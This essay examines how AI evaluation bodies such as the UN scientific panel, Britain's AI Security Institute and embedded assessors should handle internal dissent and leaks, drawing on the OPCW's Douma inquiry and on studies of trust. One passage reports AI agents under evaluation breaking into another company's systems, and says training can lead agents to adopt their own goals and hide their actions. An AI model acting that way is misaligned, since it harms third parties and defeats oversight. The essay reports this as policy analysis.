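# How international AI evaluation bodies should handle internal scientific dissent and leaks

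## What AI evaluation bodies do and why their internal disputes matter

AI evaluation bodies are organisations that test AI models, or assess the evidence about them, for governments or the public. Some are panels of scientists who summarise existing research. Others are government institutes with their own testers, or independent groups that AI companies allow to examine their systems from the inside. Few existed before 2023.

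Experts at these bodies sometimes disagree. A tester may think that a published result understates what a model can do, or a panel member may think that a summary obscures an unresolved scientific dispute. How the body handles the objection affects whether it gets the finding right and whether outsiders have reason to trust it. Older institutions have faced the same problem. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, an inspector's disagreement over an investigation in Douma, Syria, led to a leak and then a long quarrel between states.

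### Synthesis panels

A synthesis panel summarises existing research and does no testing. The most prominent is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created on 26 August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel covers only non-military AI and must give the Assembly one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

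More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. In March the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The resolution does not give the panel the right to test models or demand data from companies, so its members work from evidence gathered by others, much of which comes from developers. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel relied heavily on developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do, after warning against developers assessing their own systems.

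That preliminary report, published in July 2026, names all 40 members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the text as "a broad consensus among its members" but added that it did not expect any member to endorse every point. Neither UN officials nor governments review or approve the findings. By contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. The AI panel's report is not binding. The panel presents it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested groups, and the attendees decide how to use it.

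The panel can also issue shorter thematic briefs. It released the first in September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), sets out an obvious lesson, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and a graver one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Competent experts could easily disagree about how much weight each deserves. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former UN negotiator for developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that thematic briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel's judgement about an incident at a named company therefore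 went through the lighter of its two review processes.

The *International AI Safety Report* does similar work outside the UN. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback only. The writers, chaired by Bengio, had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. Procedures published by the UK government allow the text to note dissenting views. Bengio carries ultimate responsibility for the report, but according to its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other individual who worked on it, and readers cannot tell which expert supports a particular sentence.

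Like Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf have worked with both bodies. They sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the *Safety Report*. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected bodies would be. An expert who falls out with one body may also meet the same colleagues at the other.

### Testing institutes

A testing institute runs its own tests on models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Each government hires its own testers, without any international vote or nomination. The testers prompt the model, watch what it does and keep the logs, so they see the raw evidence themselves. The institute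 then publishes, under its own name, as much as it thinks is safe. Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so ministers, officials and developers decide what to do about their findings.

AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and began under another name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other eight members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first guidance on good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose the aim of a test, make results comparable and keep records.

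It also covers elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation is a likely source of honest disputes. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better tools or more tries, so two good testers can disagree about whether the same low score reflects the model or the test. Outsiders often cannot settle these disputes because some of the material is dangerous to publish. In a piece that AISI describes, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold some material, such as test questions about biological weapons.

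### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator working inside an AI company under an agreed scope. The arrangement was still new in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The placements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Access also varies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes access in the OpenAI pilot as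 much more restricted than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said he would grant.

Here the company chooses the assessor. The assessor sees internal evidence unavailable to outsiders and publishes its own signed finding, but nobody has to act on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what the public gets to see of an evaluation. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a member of the METR team had preferred a different interpretation from the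 published one, readers would have had almost no evidence for judging between the two.

### No inspectorate yet

No international inspectorate for AI exists. The OPCW's inspectors work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges its member states to let them in, but no treaty gives anyone a comparable right over AI models. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, but its power covers only the EU market. The UN panel wrote in July that the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability and risk "remain embryonic".

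This affects how much damage a leak can do. A state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot lawfully shut out all future inspectors because one inspector passed a document to a journalist. A company that admits assessors by agreement may be able to shut them out, or to admit them next time on narrower terms. AI bodies that adopt the OPCW's procedures will still be in a weaker position than the OPCW.

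### Dissent, leaks and protected disclosures

Public debate often confuses differing views, leaks and protected disclosures. A differing view, the kind of dissent discussed here, is a reasoned technical disagreement with a body's draft or adopted finding, raised by someone who works for that body. A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential material, whatever the motive. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing made through a channel where rules protect the person reporting from retaliation.

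Imagine an institute that has tested whether a model can help with cyberattacks and has drafted a reassuring finding. One tester thinks her team gave the model too few attempts, so she sends the head of testing a memo with her figures. She has dissented without leaking anything. A colleague who fully agrees with the draft leaks it by emailing it to a friend at the developer so that the company can prepare its press statement.

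A third employee discovers that a manager deleted the runs in which the model succeeded, and she tells the official who handles such complaints under the institute's rules. Her report is a protected disclosure. It concerns misconduct, and she can make it without having an opinion on how dangerous the model is.

Dissent can lead to a leak. If the head of testing ignores the memo, its writer may send it to a newspaper. The institute would then have to deal with both her objection and her breach of confidence. These are separate problems, because the breach has no bearing on whether the model had enough attempts, and being right about the attempts would not by itself make the breach lawful. If the institute responds only to the breach, it may leave an error in its report.

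### Legitimacy, and the vote on the UN panel

Legitimacy, in this setting, is the readiness of states, companies and the public to accept a body's findings, including those they dislike. Political scientists usually trace it to three sources: who takes part, how they do the work, and whether the results prove right. (The technical terms are input, throughput and output legitimacy.)

AI bodies are hardest to judge by their results, at least for now. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it only when it is too late. Its September brief neither predicts a severe loss of human control over AI nor treats the uncertainty as reassuring. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it gives outsiders little to check the panel against in the next year or two. Meanwhile, they can look at the membership and methods, and a public dispute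 among the experts is one of their few chances to see the methods at work.

The UN panel's membership was disputed from the start. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote when the 40 names came up on 12 February 2026. The UN's official account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, lists 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). An Associated Press story in Newsday confirms the count. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

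The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one expert, a Russian nominee, over reported links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The panel had not yet made any scientific findings, so neither country was disputing one.

The American objection matters more than the 117 to 2 vote suggests. The panel cites estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite the objection. But the US government is best placed to help or hinder the panel, and it already rejects the panel's mandate. A badly handled dispute among the members would give it a scientific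 complaint as well as a legal one.

After the vote, the British delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. Oweke points out that governments could not settle on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should make its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules. Tucker and colleagues found that the panel's preliminary report, published in July, contained no explanation of how the panel settles the report's content when members disagree. They asked the panel to publish one, including how it treats minority positions. The panel has a loose deadline, because the General Assembly will review its digital agreements in 2027 and, under the founding resolution, may then decide whether the panel's terms of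 reference continue.

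## The Douma case: how an inspector's disagreement became a leak

On the evening of 7 April 2018, as Syrian government forces fought to retake the rebel-held city of Douma, near Damascus, videos appeared online showing dead adults and children on the floors of an apartment building. Early reports put the death toll at 40 to 70 and blamed chlorine, sarin or both. Opposition groups accused the government of Bashar al-Assad, which denied the attack and accused the media wing of a rebel group of fabricating it. A week later, before any OPCW inspector had entered Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in retaliation.

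### What the inspectors could and could not say

The OPCW gave the case to its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, which mobilised nine inspectors and two interpreters. Their task, according to the OPCW's interim report (2018), was to gather facts about the alleged use of toxic chemicals as a weapon. They had no authority to identify who was responsible for any attack. The OPCW's member states gave the organisation that power in June 2018, but the mission's mandate did not change. The mission therefore assigned no blame, as DW reported in *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019).

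The two questions were hard to separate in Douma. Inspectors found two yellow industrial gas cylinders near holes in concrete roofs. One lay on a top-floor balcony at "Location 2", the building where the videos showed the bodies. The other lay on a bed at "Location 4", an apartment elsewhere in the city. Because the government had aircraft and the rebels had none, concluding that the cylinders had fallen from the air would in effect blame the government, while concluding that people had carried them there would suggest a hoax. *Denying the Obvious*, a history of the dispute on al-bab, a website about the Arab world, says the mission avoided the issue by writing that the cylinders had "impacted" the buildings without saying how.

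The inspectors also arrived late. They did not enter Douma until 21 April, three days after a security team scouting the sites came under gunfire. By then, local people had buried the dead. Syrian officials said they had no authority to open some locked apartments at Location 2, one of which the team recognised from videos of the victims. The OPCW considered exhuming bodies but did not. The inspectors therefore had to infer the cause of death from videos, witnesses and chemical traces.

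### Brendan Whelan and the symptoms

The team received laboratory results on 22 May. The laboratories found no nerve agents, which counted heavily against sarin. They did find chlorinated compounds. Two of these, bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, were in wood from the sites and do not occur naturally in wood. Chlorine gas can break down into hydrogen chloride, which can turn a resin compound in pine and similar woods into bornyl chloride. Chlorine can also form hypochlorous acid, which turns phenol in wood into trichlorophenol. But household bleach can produce trichlorophenol too, so the chemistry did not by itself prove that anyone had released chlorine gas.

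Brendan Whelan, who first became an inspector in 1998, helped to draft the interim report. The first draft, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), later leaked. In it, the team wrote that parts of the scene did not fit chlorine. Many victims had foamed heavily at the mouth and nose very soon after exposure. Most of the dead lay within a few metres of cleaner air, which the team considered inconsistent with chlorine even at high concentrations. The team offered two possible explanations but did not have enough evidence to choose between them: another, undetected poison had killed the victims, or they had died in a non-chemical incident.

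An edited version of the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), also from June, gave a very different impression. Whelan objected to the draft, and the OPCW issued a third text on 6 July. The three versions differ on the points that mattered most:

| | First draft | Edited draft | Published interim report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | A substance containing reactive chlorine had touched the samples; the team could not identify it | Chlorine or a similar chemical was present at both sites, with "high levels" of residues | Laboratories found various chlorinated compounds; work on what they mean continues |
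| Cylinders | Possible source, but too little evidence to affirm it | Likely source | Work continues |
| Symptoms | Partly inconsistent with chlorine | Missing from the summary | No findings; analysis of witness testimony continues |

The published text was more cautious than the edited draft, as Whelan had wanted. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), from its inquiry into the leak, he confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters had agreed to it. But the published text also left out the puzzle about the symptoms. Agreeing to a text that took no position on the cause of death did not commit Whelan to whatever the mission might decide later, so his agreement in July does not count for much against his later objections.

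Whelan left the OPCW at the end of August 2018, when his contract expired. The mission published its final report on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon and that the chemical was probably chlorine. Whelan wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, to challenge the findings, and said the report left out the views of toxicologists the mission had consulted.

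The OPCW responds that he had not seen the evidence. He had never joined a Fact-Finding Mission before, and he stayed at the command post in Damascus throughout his deployment because he had not completed the training for field work. He also left before the team did most of its analysis. The objection that he stayed in Damascus is weak, because someone with the videos, witness statements and toxicology could study the symptoms as well from there as from Douma.

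The point about later evidence is stronger. When the team wrote its first draft, it had interviewed 34 people, including seven reported casualties, and could not say exactly where those who reported direct exposure had been. The OPCW (2019) explained in written answers to Syria and Russia that, by the final report, the team had interviewed 39 people. Eleven were reported casualties, ten of whom said the chemical had affected them at or near Location 2. The laboratories had also analysed a second batch of 13 samples.

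Even so, the final report left Whelan's question largely open. The OPCW's press release, which Diplomat Magazine reposted as *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019), listed toxicological analysis among the evidence, but readers could not tell whether the toxicologists had agreed with each other. Russia asked how gas escaping through a three-centimetre opening into a well-ventilated room near the top of the building could have killed people mostly on lower floors. The OPCW replied that the mission had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the quantity of chlorine, because it did not know enough about the airflow, the layout of the apartments or how many people were inside.

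*Leaked OPCW documents* (al-bab, 2019) argues that the leaked papers disprove the charge that the OPCW doctored the draft and cast doubt on claims that managers systematically ignored staff. This seems right about the strongest claims in the edited draft, which never appeared in the interim report. It is less convincing about the symptoms, which the team had judged important enough for the summary of its first draft but which the published text did not mention.

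### Ian Henderson and the cylinders

The other dispute was about engineering. The mission's first draft contained the same questions that Ian Henderson, an inspector with long experience at the OPCW, would later raise. The drafters could not explain why the cylinders had so little damage compared with the concrete, or how the one at Location 4 had travelled more than three metres sideways from the hole to the bed. They asked for outside specialists, and the mission hired three, each from a different country, who worked separately and reported in December 2018. Henderson continued his own study.

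He concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. At Location 2 the cylinder lay with its nose over a hole in the balcony floor, and he thought a cylinder dropped from 500 metres or more would have had enough energy to go right through. He rejected the possibility that it had hit the terrace wall first and lost speed, because he saw too little damage on the rest of the cylinder. He thought the crater looked more like one made by an explosive such as a mortar round. At Location 4 he could not find any circumstances in which the cylinder would have passed through the roof with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were.

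The three experts started from the damage and worked backwards to the speeds, forces and paths that could have caused it. They found that the cylinder at Location 2 could have made the hole, and that a collision with the roof and walls above the balcony would have slowed it enough to stop it falling through. The mission rejected the mortar theory because it found none of the fragments expected from an explosion. A witness also said someone had lit a fire in the room below to clear the chemical, which would explain the scorching. At Location 4 the experts thought the cylinder had landed flat, which fits a hole of 166 by 105 centimetres and a cylinder of 140 by 35 with a metal frame attached. They thought it then hit the floor more slowly and bounced onto the bed.

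At Location 2, much depends on the height of the drop. The charts in the mission's report covered impact speeds of 30 to 60 metres per second. If air resistance is ignored, a cylinder dropped from 500 metres would land at about 99 metres per second, with nearly three times the energy of the fastest one in the charts. Russian officials converted the charted speeds into drops of about 45 to 180 metres and argued that no helicopter would fly that low over a battle. The OPCW answered that its experts had not assumed any height and that the report did not mention helicopters.

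Henderson assumed that the cylinders fell from at least 500 metres, although his hypotheses described the altitude as unknown, according to *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) by Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources. He simulated an impact that matched Location 2, but at a much lower speed than a fall from 500 metres would imply. Bellingcat points out that a pilot might fly lower at night to make the helicopter harder to target. If so, Henderson's simulation is compatible with an air drop, and his argument about Location 2 is much weaker.

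His argument about Location 4 depended less on height. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images and measurements, found an apparent error in the dimensions of his diagram, and Bellingcat calculated that he had drawn the cylinder about eight centimetres too long. He had also compared the hole with the bent cylinder, although the cylinder would have been straighter when it struck the roof. These mistakes weaken the diagram but do not by themselves explain how the valve survived. Outsiders could do little to check the experts' explanation because the mission had published neither their names nor their full calculations. Henderson's paper was also a summary and left out most of the data behind his simulations.

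Bellingcat also objects that Henderson never tested whether people could have placed the cylinders. This is a serious omission. If the cylinders were either dropped from the air or placed by hand, evidence against an air drop makes hand placement more likely, but Henderson still needed to ask how well a hoax would explain the bodies, the chlorine residues and the witness accounts.

### Henderson's role, and the paper nobody would accept

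Henderson said he was a member of the mission and clearly its best-qualified person to study the cylinders. The OPCW said he was not a member, because the mandates for its deployments did not name him. It described him as a liaison officer at the Damascus command post who had given the team temporary help. The practical difference was smaller than the quarrel suggests, since Henderson had taken measurements at Location 4, helped to collect samples at the hospital and later put seals on the cylinders. Back at headquarters, he was to list the information the OPCW held about the cylinders and work out what further studies would need, but he understood his assignment to include the analysis itself.

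His access is also disputed. The OPCW's investigators found that he had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' assessments. Al-bab maintains that he had the same data on the cylinders as the experts but interpreted it differently. Both accounts may be correct. The material he lacked is important for deciding whether there was a chemical attack, but less so for deciding whether a cylinder of a given size could make a given hole. The experts' reports and the testimony about the fire would still have helped him with the second question.

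Relations broke down in July 2018. After a meeting about further work on the cylinders, Henderson suggested a change to the minutes. The mission's leader, Sami Barrek, replied to the group that anyone not on his list of team members should stay out of the matter. Barrek also told Henderson not to contact outside parties, but in August Henderson recruited university professors. He later obtained written permission from a senior official. According to the OPCW, Henderson had misled the official, who did not know about Barrek's instruction. Henderson says that he was authorised to use outside engineering tools and that colleagues were excluding him without giving reasons. The professors completed a report on only one of the two cylinders.

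He received their results in late January 2019, more than a month after the official experts had reported. By his account, he began trying to submit his paper on 15 February. The earliest attempt Bellingcat could find in the leaked emails dates from 27 February, two days before publication. The OPCW had restricted the draft final report to a very small group, partly because it feared leaks and Russian hacking, so Henderson could not read the text he was trying to correct. Managers eventually decided he should give the paper to Sébastien Braha, chief of staff to the Director-General. Before their message reached him, on the afternoon of 28 February, Henderson had left the paper at the OPCW's document registry.

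Braha sent an email ordering staff to remove Henderson's analysis from the registry, along with "all traces, if any", of its delivery there. Bellingcat says the registry was not supposed to hold papers on sensitive missions, which is a plausible explanation. It was still a terrible email to send about a dissenting paper the day before the final report was published. The report appeared on 1 March and did not mention Henderson's analysis.

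Arias gave his reasons at a briefing for member states on 28 May. *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (al-bab, 2019) contains the text. He said Henderson's paper "pointed at possible attribution", which lay outside the mission's mandate. He had therefore let the mission keep one copy and arranged for Henderson to be advised to submit the paper to the Investigation and Identification Team, a new group with the power to name perpetrators. Arias also said the mission had weighed the information in the paper.

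The argument from the mandate applies to only half of the paper. The question of whether people had placed the cylinders by hand did bear on who was responsible. But the mission had itself asked its three experts whether a falling cylinder could have made the holes, and it could have answered Henderson on that point without mentioning aircraft. Colleagues had seen earlier drafts, but the final version reached the registry at a quarter to three on the day before publication, and it is difficult to see how the team could have weighed it properly in that time.

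Henderson briefed the head of the new identification team in March. In a memo to Arias that month, he wrote that he had wanted the mission and its experts to discuss his paper and "reach consensus or to agree to disagree". But the team did not begin work until June, its coordinator said in remarks published by the OPCW (2023). On about 13 May, the paper appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics and others who rejected the OPCW's findings on Douma. One of the group's members said the paper had arrived by post. The OPCW opened an inquiry but never established who had sent it.

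### How the second investigation tested the hoax theory

The identification team worked on Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. Its report (OPCW, 2023) described the forms a hoax might have taken. Actors might have pretended to be ill or to treat patients. Rebels might have brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere, spread bleach or pesticide, or put cylinders beside holes left by earlier shelling. They might also have dropped the cylinders from a neighbouring building or launched them from the ground. The team compared these possibilities with an attack from the air and an attack by other means.

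The team considered data from 70 samples to check for contamination with bleach or other chemicals. It went back to the two laboratories the Fact-Finding Mission had used and asked them to search their results for particular compounds. It also brought in a third laboratory, a forensic institute and an independent chemist. The team reviewed 66 witness statements and checked the location and metadata of videos and photographs.

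To examine the deaths, it consulted a toxicologist who had never worked on the case and used two separately developed models of how gas would spread through the building. This work addressed the relationship between chlorine, airflow and casualties, which the mission had declined to estimate in 2019.

The team gave Henderson's theory the most elaborate test. It had specialists simulate almost 80,000 trajectories, and two institutions dropped cylinders in physical trials. Three munitions specialists examined the evidence on the cylinders. An expert on terminal velocity and another on missile trajectories, both new to the case, assessed how the cylinders could have reached the two sites. The team also reviewed the work of the mission's three original experts.

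The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase and dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The cylinder at Location 2 burst on impact and released chlorine in very high concentrations, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. The cylinder at Location 4 ruptured only partly and leaked slowly. The team based these conclusions on "reasonable grounds", a standard that fact-finding bodies often use and that is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

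The team had to work without visiting the sites because Syria refused access. Syria had also told the OPCW in July 2021 that the two cylinders no longer existed, so nobody could examine them again. When the team asked Syria and Russia for concrete evidence of a hoax, they supplied none. Arias said the evidence "refuted all other alleged scenarios", according to UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. That went further than the team's own summary, in which the team wrote that it could not obtain any concrete information to support those scenarios.

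### Where the evidence points

The evidence points strongly to a chlorine attack by the Syrian government. Two groups of outside specialists, working years apart, both found that falling cylinders could explain the damage. The cylinders had tail fins, and al-bab (2019) notes that the OPCW had previously treated such fins as a sign that someone had adapted a cylinder for dropping from a height. A hoax would have required rebels under bombardment to produce 43 bodies, contaminate two buildings, arrange finned cylinders beside suitable holes and coordinate dozens of witnesses. Henderson's best argument at Location 2 depended on a minimum height that he had no direct evidence for.

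The symptoms leave more room for doubt. The June 2018 draft said the positions of the dead were hard to reconcile with chlorine at any concentration, while the 2023 report concluded that very concentrated chlorine had killed them all. The later conclusion deserves more weight because it drew on gas modelling, a new toxicologist and more testimony, but the draft was a reasonable reading of the evidence the inspectors had at the time.

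Critics have not accepted the result. Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, alleges scientific flaws in the 2023 report and calls it another attempt to cover up the truth. The Assad government, in its *Preliminary Observations Regarding the Report by the Investigation and Identification Team* (2023), accused the Fact-Finding Mission of falsifying facts and promised its own technical study. Neither accusation explains why the drop trials, the gas models and the witness accounts would all be wrong in the same direction.

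Some complaints about the 2019 report are better founded. The *Briefing note on the Final Report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues that the mission ignored every competing explanation and merged all the testimony into a single account. The first claim is overstated, because the mission did consider whether an explosive had made the crater at Location 2. The second is fair. In June 2018 the team had separated the accounts of people interviewed in Damascus, who mostly described smoke and dust, from those of people interviewed abroad. In the final report it combined them without indicating which statements came from where, so readers could not see how sharply the two groups disagreed.

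### Where a procedure could have changed the course

The OPCW had several chances to deal with the disagreements before they became public:

- In June 2018, editors could have given written reasons for removing the symptoms from the draft, and Whelan could have recorded a non-concurrence, meaning a formal refusal to agree to a draft. His agreement in July could then have come with a list of unresolved questions and the name of someone responsible for each.
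- In July 2018, Barrek could have told Henderson in writing what his task was, what he could see and where to send a contrary analysis. A single register of permissions would have stopped one official from approving work that another had restricted.
- When Whelan left in August, a colleague could have taken over his objection and reported on it before the final report went to press.
- In December 2018, when the outside experts reported, the mission could have set a deadline for contrary analyses and named a person to receive them. Henderson would probably have missed an early deadline, but he could have explained what he was waiting for.
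- On 28 February 2019, Arias could have postponed publication for a few weeks, or published on time with a note that a technical objection was under review.
- In March, he could have asked the three experts for a written reply to the engineering half of Henderson's paper and left the question of responsibility to the new team.

It is impossible to say whether any of this would have prevented the leak, because nobody knows who was behind it or what they wanted. But the OPCW would have had an answer ready on the day the paper appeared. Eight days later, it published its written replies to questions from Syria and Russia, which gave useful detail on the experts' methods but did not mention Henderson's paper.

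The full technical answer came on 27 January 2023, 44 months after the leak. The identification team did not start on Douma for roughly the first 20 of those months, and its three reports also covered four other incidents. The investigation then took two years, during a pandemic, which is not unreasonable for a question as large as who attacked a city. Henderson's question was much smaller. The mission had consulted its three experts in late 2018 and had their findings by December, so they could probably have replied to a 15-page paper about the same cylinders by the end of the summer of 2019. The OPCW may also have lost evidence by waiting. In July 2018 its staff had discussed returning to the cylinders for more measurements and metal samples, but three years later the cylinders were gone.

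## What public disputes do to a technical body's credibility

The OPCW published its Douma report without mentioning Henderson's objection, but the objection came out ten weeks later. Managers who keep a disagreement out of a report usually fear that open dissent would weaken it. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) describes consensus among experts as a stable foundation for policymaking. Ulman (2025) makes a similar argument about courts, suggesting that the US Supreme Court could ward off attempts to curb its powers by promoting consensus.

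The rival view is that hiding a disagreement does more harm, because people who discover it will wonder what else is missing. Tucker and colleagues do not go that far, but they argue that a scientific panel is valuable because it can show where its experts disagree. Researchers have tested the first view fairly often but have hardly tested the second.

### Admitting uncertainty

Most of the experiments test something milder than dissent: a source saying it is unsure of a number. The best known are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments and a field experiment with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text on unemployment, tigers or global warming. One group saw a single figure, another also saw a range, and a third read that the true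 figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

The vague sentence reduced trust more than the range did. Across the four online experiments, it lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and trust in the source by 0.21, a small one. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The team then tested a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment, where it did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians among 1,531 readers.

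Later studies agree. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with no clear difference in 23 of them.

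Even when admitting uncertainty has almost no average effect on trust, individuals can react in opposite ways. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, 25 to 49% of participants in one set of studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Prior beliefs may explain some of the difference. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to lose trust in a source that admitted uncertainty about evidence they already agreed with. If that is right, an AI institute that hedges a warning might lose trust among people who were already worried. But van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with immigration figures, a divisive subject in Britain, and did not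 find one.

### Disagreement among experts

A tester who thinks her institute has underestimated a model is disagreeing with its finding, not just reporting a wider margin of error. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and treated disagreement separately from other kinds of uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty as ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none. Most of the negative effects came from experiments in which people read that experts or studies conflicted, and the reviewers concluded that this kind of message had never had a positive effect.

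The reviewers list 17 publications in which disagreement had a negative effect, but they counted several different outcomes as negative, which weakens the case against open dissent. In ten of these, people concluded that experts were less certain, which is sensible after hearing that they disagree. Only four recorded lower credibility for the message or its source. In the other three, people became less sure themselves or less favourable to what the message recommended.

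Some of these effects could still matter, since people in one of the vaccine experiments became less willing to vaccinate after reading about a scientific controversy. But a message about vaccines can mislead by presenting a fringe claim as half of a real debate, whereas an evaluation body that publishes a competent tester's objection is reporting a real disagreement.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled results from 43 articles. Disagreement made attitudes to the subject less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations. It lowered credibility by 0.08, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. Uncertainty of any kind reduced credibility in countries where people tend to be uncomfortable with it, such as Japan and South Korea, but not elsewhere. Most of the evidence for those countries came from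 a single study, so it is too early to write different reports for different countries. The finding does suggest that an international body should not rely only on British and American experiments.

These results suggest that publishing a disagreement slightly weakens belief in the finding but has little effect on trust in the body. Weaker belief is sometimes appropriate, such as when four of nine testers think a reassuring finding is wrong.

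### Split court decisions

Courts are a closer comparison, because a panel of named experts issues one decision and some of them may publish objections. *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (Salamone, 2011) reports survey experiments on a nationally representative American sample, which found that dissent could make people who disliked a Supreme Court ruling more willing to accept it. Salamone suggests this is because a dissent shows the losing side that someone argued its case.

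The effect of dissent on public acceptance of a court's ruling depends on the subject. In a later version of the work, Salamone told people that the court had ruled either unanimously, by eight to one, or by five to four. Opponents of a ruling on privacy at work accepted it more readily when the judges had split, but opponents of a ruling on contract disputes preferred a large majority or a unanimous court. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) describes these results and an earlier American experiment in which unanimity increased support on every subject tested.

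Bentsen ran his own experiment with 1,085 people in Norway. He invented three Supreme Court rulings and told some participants that the judges had been unanimous, some that they had split three to two, and others nothing about the vote. Hearing of a split raised acceptance of a ruling on child asylum seekers by 9 percentage points compared with no information. Hearing that the judges were unanimous raised it by 5 points, which could have been chance. Neither message clearly affected acceptance of the other two rulings.

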